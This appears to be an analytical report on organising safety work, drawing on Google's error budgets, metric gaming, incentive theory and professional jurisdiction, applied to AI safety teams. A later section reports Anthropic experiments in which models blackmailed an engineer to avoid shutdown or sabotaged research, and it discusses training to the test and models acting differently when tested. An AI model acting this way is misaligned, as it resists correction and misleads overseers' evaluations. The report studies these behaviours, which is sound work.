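Suppose an executive lets the search team launch during the freeze. Even if the launch goes well and the executive had a good reason to allow it, the search team now expects another exception, so next month it has less reason to worry about the albums team's testing. The reliability engineers then go back to arguing about tests they know little about. An executive who looks at one release at a time is likely to overlook this harm.

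Managers can also override a freeze by lowering the objective. Changing it from 99.9% to 99.5% would raise the photo service's allowance from 1,000 failures to 5,000 and end the freeze immediately. Google allows this, and it may be right if users are happy with the less reliable service, but a freeze is a bad time to find that out. Thurgood's policy is due for reconsideration on a fixed date, almost a year after its approval. Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns of an objective "without teeth", which people know about but don't use to make decisions. Such an objective is much like the control charts at the pin plant that an operator filled in and filed.

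TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* argues that error budgets can work without a separate reliability team if developers and product owners stop releases when the rules require it. Calculating an error budget doesn't require a specialist, but without a reliability team, a product team would have to block its own launch. Google says that self-policing depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop launches.

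Treynor Sloss argues that reliability should have its own leader because it is "important, but only occasionally urgent". Outages are infrequent, so a busy team gradually spends less time preventing them, until it has several in a row and needs 18 months to recover. He also says that engineers who arrive from a rival that opposes separate reliability teams all change their minds within 18 months. That isn't strong evidence, because they had chosen to work at Google and were talking to the vice-president in charge. The argument about urgency is better, and it applies equally to security.

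### Choosing which services to run

Reliability engineers can also refuse to run a service. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the production readiness review that a few of them carry out before taking one on. They check, for example, whether an update would affect too much of the system at once and whether every user-visible failure triggers an alert. They then agree on improvements with the developers and help make them. The review typically took two or three engineers two or three quarters, which is one reason Google began building shared platforms that meet the standards by default.

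A service that fails the review stays online, but its developers have to keep running it themselves. The reliability engineers can refuse to run the service but can't block it. This still gives them leverage because more teams want their help than they can support. Google also takes each additional reliability engineer out of the same staff allowance as the developers, which gives a product team a reason to build a service that needs few reliability engineers.

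The 50% cap on routine operational work protects the specialists after they accept a service. Google measures the workload every quarter and can redirect or dissolve a team that keeps exceeding the cap. Reliability engineers can also transfer to other teams. Treynor Sloss tells developers that if they build an "ops disaster", his engineers will leave, he will let them, and the developers will get the service back.

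Google describes two cases in which it handed work back. In one, reliability engineers supported the tools that protect Google's products from abuse. They wanted to analyse each change carefully, while the abuse team needed to respond quickly to attacks. Over several years, the abuse team set up its own infrastructure group, Ares, and learned production work from the reliability engineers. Ares rebuilt the system so that most new features no longer needed the reliability engineers' review. The reliability engineers then stopped supporting the abuse team directly and concentrated on the underlying infrastructure. Google says development sped up and reliability didn't suffer.

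Ares is one of the clearest examples of successful absorption in these industries, though Google gives no figures for it. The team started with engineers who already knew how to run large services and had years to learn the rest from specialists who remained nearby.

The other case went less well. After a decade of working together, two reliability teams and the developers of a data system critical to Google's revenue had stopped communicating well, partly because the developers were busy building a replacement. Google disbanded both reliability teams and made the developers responsible for running both the old system and the new one. The developers knew the code and often fixed problems faster, but they had more operational work and some trouble learning how to do it. Google says that if relations had been better, the developers would have taken the system back only until it was stable.

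Site reliability engineers can effectively threaten to hand a service back to its developers because the developers would then have to take its night-time calls. If a security group made the same threat, the product team might welcome it.

### Failures too rare to count

An error budget counts all failures of the same kind equally. Google gives the example of an address book that sometimes fails to load a profile picture and sometimes shows one user's private contacts to another. A few missing pictures are a nuisance, but Google would consider shutting down the whole service to stop the leak. An ordinary indicator might miss the leak. Google's *Example SLO Document* counts only server-error messages as failures, so a page that promptly displayed a stranger's contacts would count as a success.

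For very rare failures, the numbers themselves give out. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a limit of one in a million, the rule gives the three million clean trials mentioned earlier. If the system fails once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

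Software can run that many tests. At ten seconds each, 1,000 computers would finish three million in a little over eight hours. Making the trials independent and similar to real use is much harder. If a tester asks an AI model 1,000 questions 3,000 times each, and whether it fails depends mostly on the question, the evidence is closer to that from 1,000 trials than from three million. Even with no failures, it would only support an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate. The results also apply only to the version tested, and a team that releases daily has a new version every day.

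### Google's turn to hazard analysis

By 2024, Google's reliability leaders had concluded that error budgets were not enough. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) wrote in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX, that these budgets had suited fairly simple web services. Google's products now risked losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data, which meant "error budgets of zero". A team can't use a budget of zero to decide how much risk to take this month, because the first failure exceeds it, and by then the loss has happened.

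Google therefore added System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Analysts list the actions by which one part of a system controls another and ask when each would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or lasts the wrong length of time. The analysts then work out how each problem could arise, including through false information. They are looking for hazard states, in which nothing has failed yet but the wrong conditions would lead to a loss.

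Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate this with an outage in 2021. A Google program reduced the computing resources reserved for services that weren't using them. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new allowance well below what the service needed. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction caused no failed requests until it took effect, so an error budget would have given no warning of the major outage that followed. Google's engineers had put a lot of work into the formula for adjusting the allowance, but they had a weaker understanding of how the program got its information.

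Each analysis took weeks of engineering time, and together they found hundreds of dangerous scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many outages Google avoided, and the people who reported them lead the work. The analysis of the 2021 program also seems to have come after the outage, when the flaw was easier to see. Google has at least kept using the method. Two of its employees and an MIT researcher taught it at a March 2026 workshop, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*.

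Hazard analysis doesn't give specialists the same leverage as an error budget, because it produces a list of things to fix, and a long list doesn't automatically stop a launch. For the worst failures, specialists therefore have to go back to persuading someone, unless they have direct authority over release, as the quality unit in a medicines factory does.

### Error budgets for AI

*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes error budgets for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The budget is (1 − objective) × the number of decisions, so an agent that decides 50,000 refund requests a month with an objective of 99.5% may make 250 mistakes. The agent's freedom depends on how much of the budget remains. It might on its own approve refunds of up to $500 while 200 mistakes remain, but only up to $50 when 50 remain. This is more flexible than a freeze and also limits the damage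 from the next mistake.

The proposal counts invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns against the same budget. If each counts as one mistake, an agent that publishes the whole customer database still has 249 left. A company could give worse failures more weight, but it would then have to decide how many wrong refunds equal one leaked database, and monitoring can't determine that.

An error budget also depends on an accurate count of errors. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which proposes a similar "failure budget", examined 50 publicly reported failures of AI systems and found that standard monitoring would have missed 53% of them. If the same were true of the refund agent, a company that had counted 200 mistakes would have about 425, well over its limit. Publicly reported incidents are an unusual sample, so the true share could be quite different. Checks can also fail without anyone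 noticing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system in which 67 checks had been running on empty text for months. The remedy was to plant violations and see whether the checks caught them.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes the more basic objection that AI systems fail in new and unpredictable ways, so nobody can quantify their failures the way site reliability engineers do. This is convincing for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, but too strong for familiar ones. A company can count how often a model refuses a harmless request, even if it can't predict which request the model will refuse next.

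Budgets suit AI failures that are frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate while counting:

| Failure | Can a company count it? | Can people tolerate some? | Suitable for a budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | Yes | Yes, the user can rephrase it | Yes |
| Making up an answer instead of admitting ignorance | Yes, using questions with no answer | Usually, but not about drug doses | For ordinary questions |
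| Filing a customer's complaint in the wrong category | Yes, by checking a sample | Yes, if staff can move it | Yes |
| Deleting the only copy of a customer's files | Probably too rare | No | No |
| Giving working instructions for a weapon | Too rare, and hard to test safely | No | No |

The imaginary AI company described earlier already had most of an error budget. Its 5% limit on made-up answers amounts to a 95% objective, or a budget of 100 made-up answers in a test of 2,000 unanswerable questions. But the training team's own lead could sign exceptions. Under a policy like Thurgood's, the safety group would do the counting, a model that exceeded the limit would not ship until the count came down, and only someone above both groups could grant an exception. A small safety group could then influence all 12 models a year without arguing about each one.

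The same policy would be a poor way to keep a model from giving out instructions for weapons. A limit of one such answer in a million would allow 100 sets of instructions a day from a model that gives 100 million answers a day. Treynor Sloss describes the right target as whatever users will be happy with for the price they pay. But the victims of a weapon may never have used the model, and they gain nothing from its faster releases.

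## When a measure replaces the duty it stands for

A release freeze is only as useful as the count it depends on, and people held responsible for a count can learn to manipulate it. In one software organisation, managers ran a report every Friday at noon to see how many bugs each team still had open. Product managers closed their bugs at about 11am and reopened them that afternoon. *Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics*, a paper on measuring software security, gives this as an example of a number that wasted everyone's time.

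Metric displacement occurs when people pursue the number used to report on a duty instead of the duty itself. The Friday bugs are a crude case, close to fraud. More often, people do real work, but only the work that moves the number. Suppose the steel pin plant pays its operator a bonus for each day the defect count stays inside the chart's limits. The operator starts fitting a fresh blade just before taking the daily sample. Changing the blade is real work and the count is accurate, but the pins made on the old blade are no better than before. This differs from ceremonial adoption, in which the operator would file the chart without changing the blade.

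Metric displacement occurs in an organisation when a manager tracks someone's duty through a number, and that person starts working to improve the number instead of carrying out the duty. It is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which Open Security Architecture gives in its usual form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Absorption makes this more likely because it changes who judges the work. A security adviser who reads a threat model can notice that the team forgot the nightly job that opens the same pictures. If 50 product teams write their own threat models, a manager can't read them all and instead asks for something every team can report, such as bugs closed or days taken to fix them. The teams also want a target, because they have a launch date to meet and most of them can't tell excellent security work from adequate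 work.

The US State Department used a program called iPost to score the security weaknesses of Windows computers at its offices around the world, and local staff were supposed to bring the scores down. According to Nextgov's *State defends security system against GAO* (2011), the department said that measured risk fell by 89% in 12 months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, agreed in its *Information Security* (2011) that the scores motivated officials to fix weaknesses. But the scores covered only Windows machines, although the network also had about 5,000 routers and switches, and the department could not show how far the scores reflected the actual risk. GAO did not report that anyone neglected the routers, but administrators could improve their office's score by patching a Windows machine and not by securing a router.

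### Two tasks and one reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why a reward can do harm even if nobody cheats. In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one, perhaps with some error. Pay is a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured results. The rate makes the worker try harder, but it also affects which task gets the effort.

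Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill students in the basic skills the test covered and neglect curiosity and writing.

In the extreme case, an hour of work takes the same effort whichever task it goes to, so a worker spends every hour on the task that earns a bonus, however small the bonus is. Suppose a model-training team has to improve the score on a safety test and also search for failures that the test misses. Both tasks are essential, so let the value of a week's work be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a plain salary, the team works 40 hours and is willing to divide them as its manager asks, so an even split gives a value of 20 × 20 = 400. With a bonus for the test score, the team works 50 hours, all of them on the test, and the value is 50 × 0 = 0. In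 this case, the manager should not offer a bonus.

This result holds only if people do some useful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that workers enjoy their work up to a point. If the team would never search for hidden failures on salary alone, removing the bonus gains nothing.

Most teams are less extreme. Suppose each extra hour on the test takes only half an hour away from the search, because the team makes up the rest by working longer. An hour on the test is worth $100 to the company and an hour of searching is worth $120. If the team doesn't mind risk, the best reward for an hour of measured work is

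α = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the unmeasured time lost for each extra measured hour. Here α is 100 − 0.5 × 120, or $40. A manager who thought only about the test would offer $100. If an hour of searching were worth $200, the best reward would be zero, and above that the company should discourage work on the test, useful though it is. An inaccurate measure calls for a smaller reward still when workers dislike risk, because part of their pay then depends on luck.

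The two tasks can also help each other. If work on the test shows the team where else to look, d is negative and the company should reward that work more generously. So weak incentives are better when the unmeasured work is valuable and competes with the measured work for the same hours.

A company can also encourage unmeasured work by weakening the reward for whatever competes with it. For a training team, the reward to weaken may be a bonus for launching on time more than any reward tied to safety.

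Holmstrom and Milgrom then considered an employer who divides many tasks between two workers. They found that each task should have one owner, and that one worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest. The employer can then tie the second worker's pay closely to measured results without drawing effort away from the first worker's tasks. I find this the best theoretical argument against moving all safety work into training teams. It implies that the safety work nobody can score belongs in a separate job, with pay that doesn't depend on scores. But Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that some tasks can't be separated. A factory worker on piece rates can always trade care for speed, and a training team that chooses data to improve a test score also affects how the model will behave elsewhere.

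### Fast fixes and call quotas

Time to fix is a popular measure in software security, and a developer can improve it without making the software much safer. *Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics* gives the example of a program that crashes when someone presses Ctrl-X. The quick repair is to make the program check for Ctrl-X, but the underlying fault is that the program doesn't check its input properly. Suppose one developer blocks Ctrl-X in a day, then spends a day on each of the next two keys that people report. A second developer spends five days making the program check all its input, so the other two keys never cause a crash for anyone to report. The first developer has closed three bugs at an average of one day each, and the second has closed one in five days.

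Counts of security flaws are just as easy to improve. A company that finds 80% of its flaws itself can cut its published total by 80% if it stops looking. *Vulnerability Metrics and Reporting* (2024), from H-ISAC, a group in which health organisations share security information, calls counts by severity an inadequate way to judge whether repairs are succeeding. These warnings come from practitioners and don't establish how common the abuses are.

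Deming had made a similar complaint about quotas. In one of his examples, Christine's job could be to make 25 calls an hour or to give callers courteous satisfaction. "It can not be both", he wrote (quoted in Goodreads' *Out of the Crisis Quotes*). At 25 calls an hour, each caller gets 2.4 minutes. His eleventh point told managers to eliminate quotas on the factory floor and management by numbers. Deming wrote that a numerical goal leads to "distortion and faking", especially when the system can't meet it.

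*Day 7* (Neave, 2022), part of a course on Deming's ideas, explains that a manager can use the same number for guidance or for judgment. At the pin plant, a manager who uses a count of 31 for guidance sends somebody to check the machine. If the count decides the operator's pay, the operator has a reason to record only 27. Cut-offs make this worse. Neave mentions a furniture shop that paid 10% commission on weekly sales of $7,000 or more and 5% on anything less, so the last cent needed to reach $7,000 was worth about $350 to the salesperson. The imaginary AI company's 5% limit on made-up answers has the same defect. Its training team can release the model once it cuts the rate from 5.1% to 4.9%, but gains nothing by cutting it further to 1%.

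Deming's objection went further than the two-task model supports. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that manufacturers who pay piece rates often monitor quality carefully, and in their model strong rewards can work well when quality is monitored. That seems right to me. Christine's quota would do much less harm if somebody also listened to a sample of her calls.

### Patents in photography and paint

If measured work drives out unmeasured work, the loss may not appear for years. Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process management and technological innovation*, looked for such a loss in two industries from 1980 to 1999. Photography was moving from film to digital technology, while paint makers were mostly cutting costs and reducing solvents. They counted each firm's ISO 9000 certifications as a sign of how much it standardised its processes, and measured how far each of its patents built on knowledge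 the firm had used in earlier patents.

As photography firms gained certifications, they produced significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm. They also produced fewer patents that drew less than 40% on the firm's existing knowledge, and more that drew 80% or more on it. The effect in paint was similar but weaker. Benner's later study, *Dynamic or static capabilities*, followed photography firms through a decade of the change to digital and found that more process management dampened their response.

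A firm that had already decided to concentrate on its existing business might both seek certification and stop exploring, so certification may not have caused all of the decline. The study also doesn't show that anyone was trying to reach a particular number. But the two-task model predicts this pattern when some work is easy to measure and the rest isn't. The pattern is also mild evidence that ISO 9000 was more than ceremony, because certification shouldn't have affected what firms invented if it didn't change how they worked.

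Benner told Knowledge at Wharton that a company trying to improve its innovation by managing its patent process might judge success by the number of patents, because counting them is easier than judging how new they are. The company could well get more patents, each less important than its earlier ones.

### Training a model on cases like the test

Safety evaluations create the same problem for AI developers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behaviour out. The researchers tested the models in three kinds of situation, where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the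 time.

The researchers began with what they call the obvious first step. They had Claude generate many dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well. They then tried examples in which the AI also gave good reasons for its behaviour. Finally, they tried a different kind of data, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The approximate results were as follows, with the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

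| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour and reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The models in the last two rows have the same score, but they weren't equally well behaved. Anthropic's separate automated audit looked for a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misbehaviour, although its training data was much less like the test.

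The reasons mattered in the advice data too. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents also change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

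A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same gap. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on such dilemmas.

These experiments mostly used small and mid-sized Claude models, the audit covers a limited set of failures, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Still, the experiments show that a training team can reach an excellent score in two ways, but only one of them makes the model much better elsewhere.

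Suppose a company rates its training team on this test alone. The team would probably start by training on dilemmas like those in the test, as Anthropic's researchers did, and could stop as soon as the score reached 1%. The advice data takes far less text, but somebody has to think of it, and a team already at 1% would have no reason to keep looking. Its manager would see 1% with either dataset, even if the model couldn't recognise a test. The test would also stop being a reliable warning, because the model could score well on it and still misbehave as much as before in other situations.

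Training directly on a test is sometimes right. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick that gets a model to ignore its limits, where passing the test fulfills nearly all of the duty. Blackmail in a fictional dilemma, by contrast, was a sign of a much broader problem.

### Hidden tests, changing tests and human judgement

The most direct remedy is a held-out test, which the developers do not use for training. Anthropic now includes such tests in its standard process for fixing behaviour problems. If a company's training team does its own safety work, another group should write and keep the test questions, because the training team has the strongest reason to look at them.

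Even a hidden test becomes less reliable the more it is used. Suppose a training team submits 20 versions of a model, all of which make up answers 5% of the time, and the safety group tries each on 200 hidden questions. By luck alone, the best version will typically make up only five answers, a rate of 2.5%. If the team releases that version and reports its score, the reported failure rate will be half the true one, even though the team never saw the questions. The safety group can correct this by testing the chosen version again on new questions and by limiting how many versions a team may submit. Neither step will reveal kinds of failure that the group's members haven't thought of.

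Changing the test questions regularly makes them harder to train for. But a new test may be easier or harder than the old one, so the company can no longer tell whether a better score means a better model. It could keep one old test unchanged to follow the trend, provided no bonus or release depends on it.

Using several measures together also helps. *Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics* suggests that a software company track both how many patches come out on the promised date and how many it has to reissue because they were faulty. A developer who rushes a patch to improve the first number will probably worsen the second. This works when the company knows what people will sacrifice to improve a number and can count it, but it doesn't protect the parts of the duty that neither number covers.

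For those parts, somebody has to judge the work itself. A specialist could read a sample of the model's conversations, ask why the team chose its training data, and invent a situation unlike any in the test. If the team had trained the model on dilemmas like those in the test, the specialist would probably ask whether the good behaviour carried over to other situations. Such audits are slow, and two auditors may disagree. The team also loses the main advantage of an error budget, because a specialist who says that a model with a 1% score isn't ready has to persuade someone who wants to release it.

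## Who owns a technique: the theory of professional jurisdiction

A specialist who wants to hold back a model with a good score is more likely to succeed if the company already accepts that such decisions belong to specialists. Sociologists call an occupation's recognised claim to control a kind of work its jurisdiction. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott studied how occupations such as medicine, law and librarianship gained and lost jurisdiction, and argued that they are always competing for it.

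### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. At the steel pin plant, diagnosis means deciding that 31 defective pins in a day's sample point to a special cause. Inference means working out that the cause is probably a worn blade, and treatment means replacing the blade. Shewhart's control chart turned diagnosis into arithmetic that any operator can do, but the operator still has to infer what went wrong.

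Occupations defend and extend their claims with abstract knowledge, meaning an understanding of why their methods work that they can also apply to new problems. Abbott thought such knowledge mattered more than licences, which beauticians also have. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he wrote that "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks".

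Deming did this at the shoe factory by treating the owner's complaint about careless workers as a question about variation. This involved a statistician in buying thread, which had been the owner's job. His claim that most defects come from the system may have been true, but it also made nearly everything managers do a subject for people who understood variation.

Occupations make their claims to control work in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. The quality unit in a medicines factory has a legal claim, so the manufacturer can't eliminate it by reorganising. Microsoft was able to end its testers' claim because they had one only in the workplace.

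### The possible settlements

Few occupations get full control of their work, and most disputes end in a compromise. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, set out Abbott's list of these settlements. The older industries have examples of the main ones:

| Settlement | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | One group controls the task and the final decision | The quality unit in a medicines factory approves or rejects every batch |
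| Subordination | One group works under another's direction | Early factory inspectors worked for production supervisors |
| Division of labour | Two groups control separate parts of the task as equals | Microsoft's developers tested small pieces of code, and its testers tested the pieces together |
| Intellectual control | One group controls the knowledge and lets others do the work | Microsoft's central security team maintained the methods that product teams used |
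| Advisory control | One group may comment on another's decisions and partly modify them | During a project, Microsoft's security advisers could warn managers, but the product team owned the plan |

Abbott also lists client differentiation, in which different groups serve different clients. Google comes close to this when its reliability engineers run some services and leave the rest to developers.

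A group can have a different settlement for each task. Microsoft's security specialists had intellectual control of the methods and advisory control during a project. In the final review they had nearly full control, unless an executive overruled them.

Kroezen and colleagues applied the list to prescribing, which doctors once controlled. By 2011, seven of the countries they studied let nurses prescribe in some form. In one model, nurses diagnose the patient and choose the medicine, which gives them nearly the same control as doctors. The second model is a division of labour in which a doctor diagnoses the patient and a nurse then prescribes. A third lets nurses supply a named medicine to any patient who meets written conditions. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses draw up these conditions together, so they have intellectual control as a team, while the individual nurse supplies the medicine.

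Nurses seemed to get wider rights where efficiency was the main reason for the change. If the same is true in companies, specialists who hand over a technique to save everyone time may lose more authority than they expected.

### What happens to the former owners

Abbott's theory implies a prediction about any technique that specialists learn to write down:

1. Specialists control a task while it needs judgement that other people lack.
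2. Writing the technique down as a routine removes most of the need for that judgement.
3. The employer gives the routine to whoever can do it most cheaply or conveniently.
4. Specialists with abstract knowledge can use it to claim other work.

Therefore, the former owners must move to harder problems, keep control of the technique's theory while others apply it, or shrink.

Library cataloguing followed this course. It was once a specialist skill, but librarians codified it and it passed to clerical staff, according to *The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's book of the same name. Some library schools now teach how to design easy-to-use software, a newer problem that computer scientists had neglected.

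The history of factory statisticians fits the conclusion better than the premises. They wrote down how to use the control chart and taught it to operators, while people like Deming kept the theory and went on to advise managers. But the chart didn't always become part of regular practice, and many of Eastman Chemical's trainees never got to use it. The third premise holds only if an employer who hands over a technique also provides the time and a reason to use it.

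Testing mostly shrank as an occupation at Microsoft, although some testers became developers. Testers had been automating their work since the 1990s and kept their jobs until 2014, so writing the technique down was not enough by itself to take the work away from them. Microsoft also had to decide it wanted faster releases. The testers' skill at thinking of unusual cases was valuable, but they don't seem to have had a body of theory that developers recognised as belonging to testers.

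Security researchers did much better. They handed scanning and much of threat modelling to developers, but kept the work of inventing new attacks and several other central functions. Attackers help them keep this work by continually producing problems that nobody has a routine for.

These cases suggest a narrower rule, that a group survives losing a technique if it has a theory of its own. But it is easy to decide which groups had a theory after seeing which ones survived. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, complain that Abbott's concept of jurisdiction lacks testable parameters. According to the review of Abbott's book, the theory can show where occupations will compete but not which will win. "Move up, keep the theory or shrink" also covers nearly everything that could happen to a group.

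The second premise has a different weakness. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* describes the view of the researchers Pakarinen and Huising that expertise depends on interactions between people, so nobody can simply write it down and separate it from its social setting. If they are right, a team that receives the written method may still lack some of what made it work.

### Safety staff who collected the waste

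In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) followed two groups of safety specialists at a large American research university for two years. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones. The groups had similar qualifications and the same formal authority, and they oversaw 71 of the same laboratories. Neither could rely on formal authority alone, because a professor who ran a laboratory could ignore them or make their work difficult.

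The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They reviewed planned experiments, gave annual training and inspected each laboratory once a year, while contractors and laboratory staff handled waste and supplies. The officers also read the scientists' papers and hoped the scientists would see them as peers. The health physicists did the same expert work, but they also delivered supplies, collected waste and checked for contamination at least every two weeks. The most senior health physicist once climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters.

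During the study, the university tried to make its academic departments responsible for routine safety, which this report calls absorption. It needed the specialists to put their knowledge into manuals and checklists. Both groups of specialists, the health physicists and the biosafety officers, pretended to cooperate but avoided writing anything down. Researchers' complaints then gave the managers a reason to intervene. Huising recorded seven complaints about the health physicists, who settled all of them inside the laboratories. Of 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 reached managers, who made the officers write standard procedures and moved much of the oversight to the departments. The managers also gave the health physicists more staff and money, along with one of the officers' tasks, the disposal of contaminated needles and glass.

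Health physicists and biosafety officers had both told researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, and researchers hated the rule. When they complained to a health physicist, he sympathised, told them to close the door anyway, and put his head in over the next two days to check. The biosafety officers reprimanded people at the annual inspection. When the departments' safety coordinators asked which regulation required closed doors, the officers admitted that they had made the rule themselves, using their professional judgement. The university changed the policy and replaced the signs.

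This reverses the order in Abbott's prediction. The biosafety officers had too little support to refuse to write their work down, and they then lost it, but not because they had written it down. Whether a technique is "routine" evidently depends partly on who can demand a manual for it.

Huising measured complaints and control of the work, and did not show that laboratories were safer under the health physicists. The health physicists' radiation committee was also registered with the federal nuclear regulator, which may have made researchers less willing to challenge them. Quiet repairs kept researchers cooperative, but one health physicist said they left no record and "no one outside the laboratory knows about the problem". Boeing's inspectors had complained about the same kind of unrecorded repair. Radiation laboratories would have looked better than they were to a university that counted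 only recorded problems.

### Army therapists and their commanders

Specialists who spend a lot of time with the people they oversee may start to want what those people want. DiBenigno (2016), in *Warriors versus experts*, studied this risk in the US Army, where mental health staff treated soldiers but couldn't order commanders to follow their advice. The Army regularly assessed whether commanders had at least 90% of their sub-units ready to deploy, according to NNED, so a soldier excused from a field exercise was a problem for the commander, while the therapists cared about the soldier's recovery. Therapists stereotyped commanders as "bullies", and commanders stereotyped therapists as "Berkeley hippies".

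DiBenigno spent 30 months studying four combat brigades on one Army post. Each had its own clinic, but the clinics organised their staff differently. MIT Sloan's *Can organizational change help the Army address PTSD?* reports that in two brigades, therapists and commanders rarely got to know each other, and commanders followed 18% of the therapists' recommendations. In the other two, each therapist worked in the clinic among other therapists but looked after particular units and dealt with the same commanders over a long period. Those commanders followed 90% of recommendations.

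DiBenigno calls the second arrangement "anchored personalization". Because the therapists knew commanders personally, they weren't ignored, and their colleagues in the clinic kept them from adopting the commanders' aims. Therapists fully embedded in a brigade also got to know its commanders, but Yale Daily News reports that they were at high risk of losing sight of their patients' recovery because they had no colleagues nearby with the same goal.

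The 90% figure can't show that the therapists stayed independent, because a therapist who recommended only what commanders already wanted would reach 100%. In the successful brigades, therapists sometimes let a soldier attend a training exercise under extra supervision and in a less stressful role, which could be good treatment or a concession to the commander. Better evidence comes from soldiers who needed watching for 24 hours. In one of the unsuccessful brigades, such a soldier had to sleep on a cot at the unit's front desk, which was humiliating and bad for recovery. In a successful one, the commander gave something up for the patient's benefit by having the soldier sleep at a sergeant's house.

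The arrangement is less efficient, because a therapist with a free hour can't see a soldier from someone else's unit. It also takes time that busy clinics may not have. In a later study of more Army posts, DiBenigno found that therapists with heavy caseloads and no time to meet commanders mostly failed to gain any influence over them. It helped to meet a commander before a disagreement arose.

Microsoft's 2014 reorganisation weakened a similar anchor for its security advisers by putting their central group inside a product division.

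### Ethics staff whom everyone agreed with

AI ethics workers in technology companies met less hostility than the Army's therapists but had similar trouble getting results. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics or "responsible AI" workers at such companies. Product teams were generally friendly, and one interviewee described their usual reaction as "I'm happy to help you". But the workers struggled to get their recommendations carried out because senior managers had given them little authority and few resources.

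They struggled to get attention for anything that might delay a launch. Their companies rewarded measurable results, and it was hard to prove that an ethics recommendation had prevented harm. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on to persuade people. The long relationships that worked in the Army would be hard to build at a company that reorganises its teams every few months.

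Workers who raised a problem took a personal risk because the organisation gave them so little support, and the risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, Ali and colleagues found. Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst stories may have been unable to talk. The study is still useful for showing that a friendly reception is poor evidence of influence, since it can hide a refusal that a commander would have to state openly.

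### Safety researchers and ordinary post-training

A safety method that only its inventors can run won't protect many models, so most successful methods will eventually become routine, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. At the imaginary AI company, the method for getting a model to answer "I don't know" is now routine. The diagnosis is a score on unanswerable questions and the treatment is a training run, and the training team can do both. The method still requires inference when a model starts giving made-up answers again for no obvious reason. In March, an engineer on the training team traced one such case to a new batch of data, so the inference has partly moved to that team too, though only to one person.

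The safety group could turn to a problem that has no routine method yet, such as whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. It could also keep intellectual control of the old method by writing the hidden tests and deciding when the method needs revision. This work takes staff and computing time, and a company that thinks bluffing is a solved problem may not want to pay for them. If the group gets neither, it will probably shrink.

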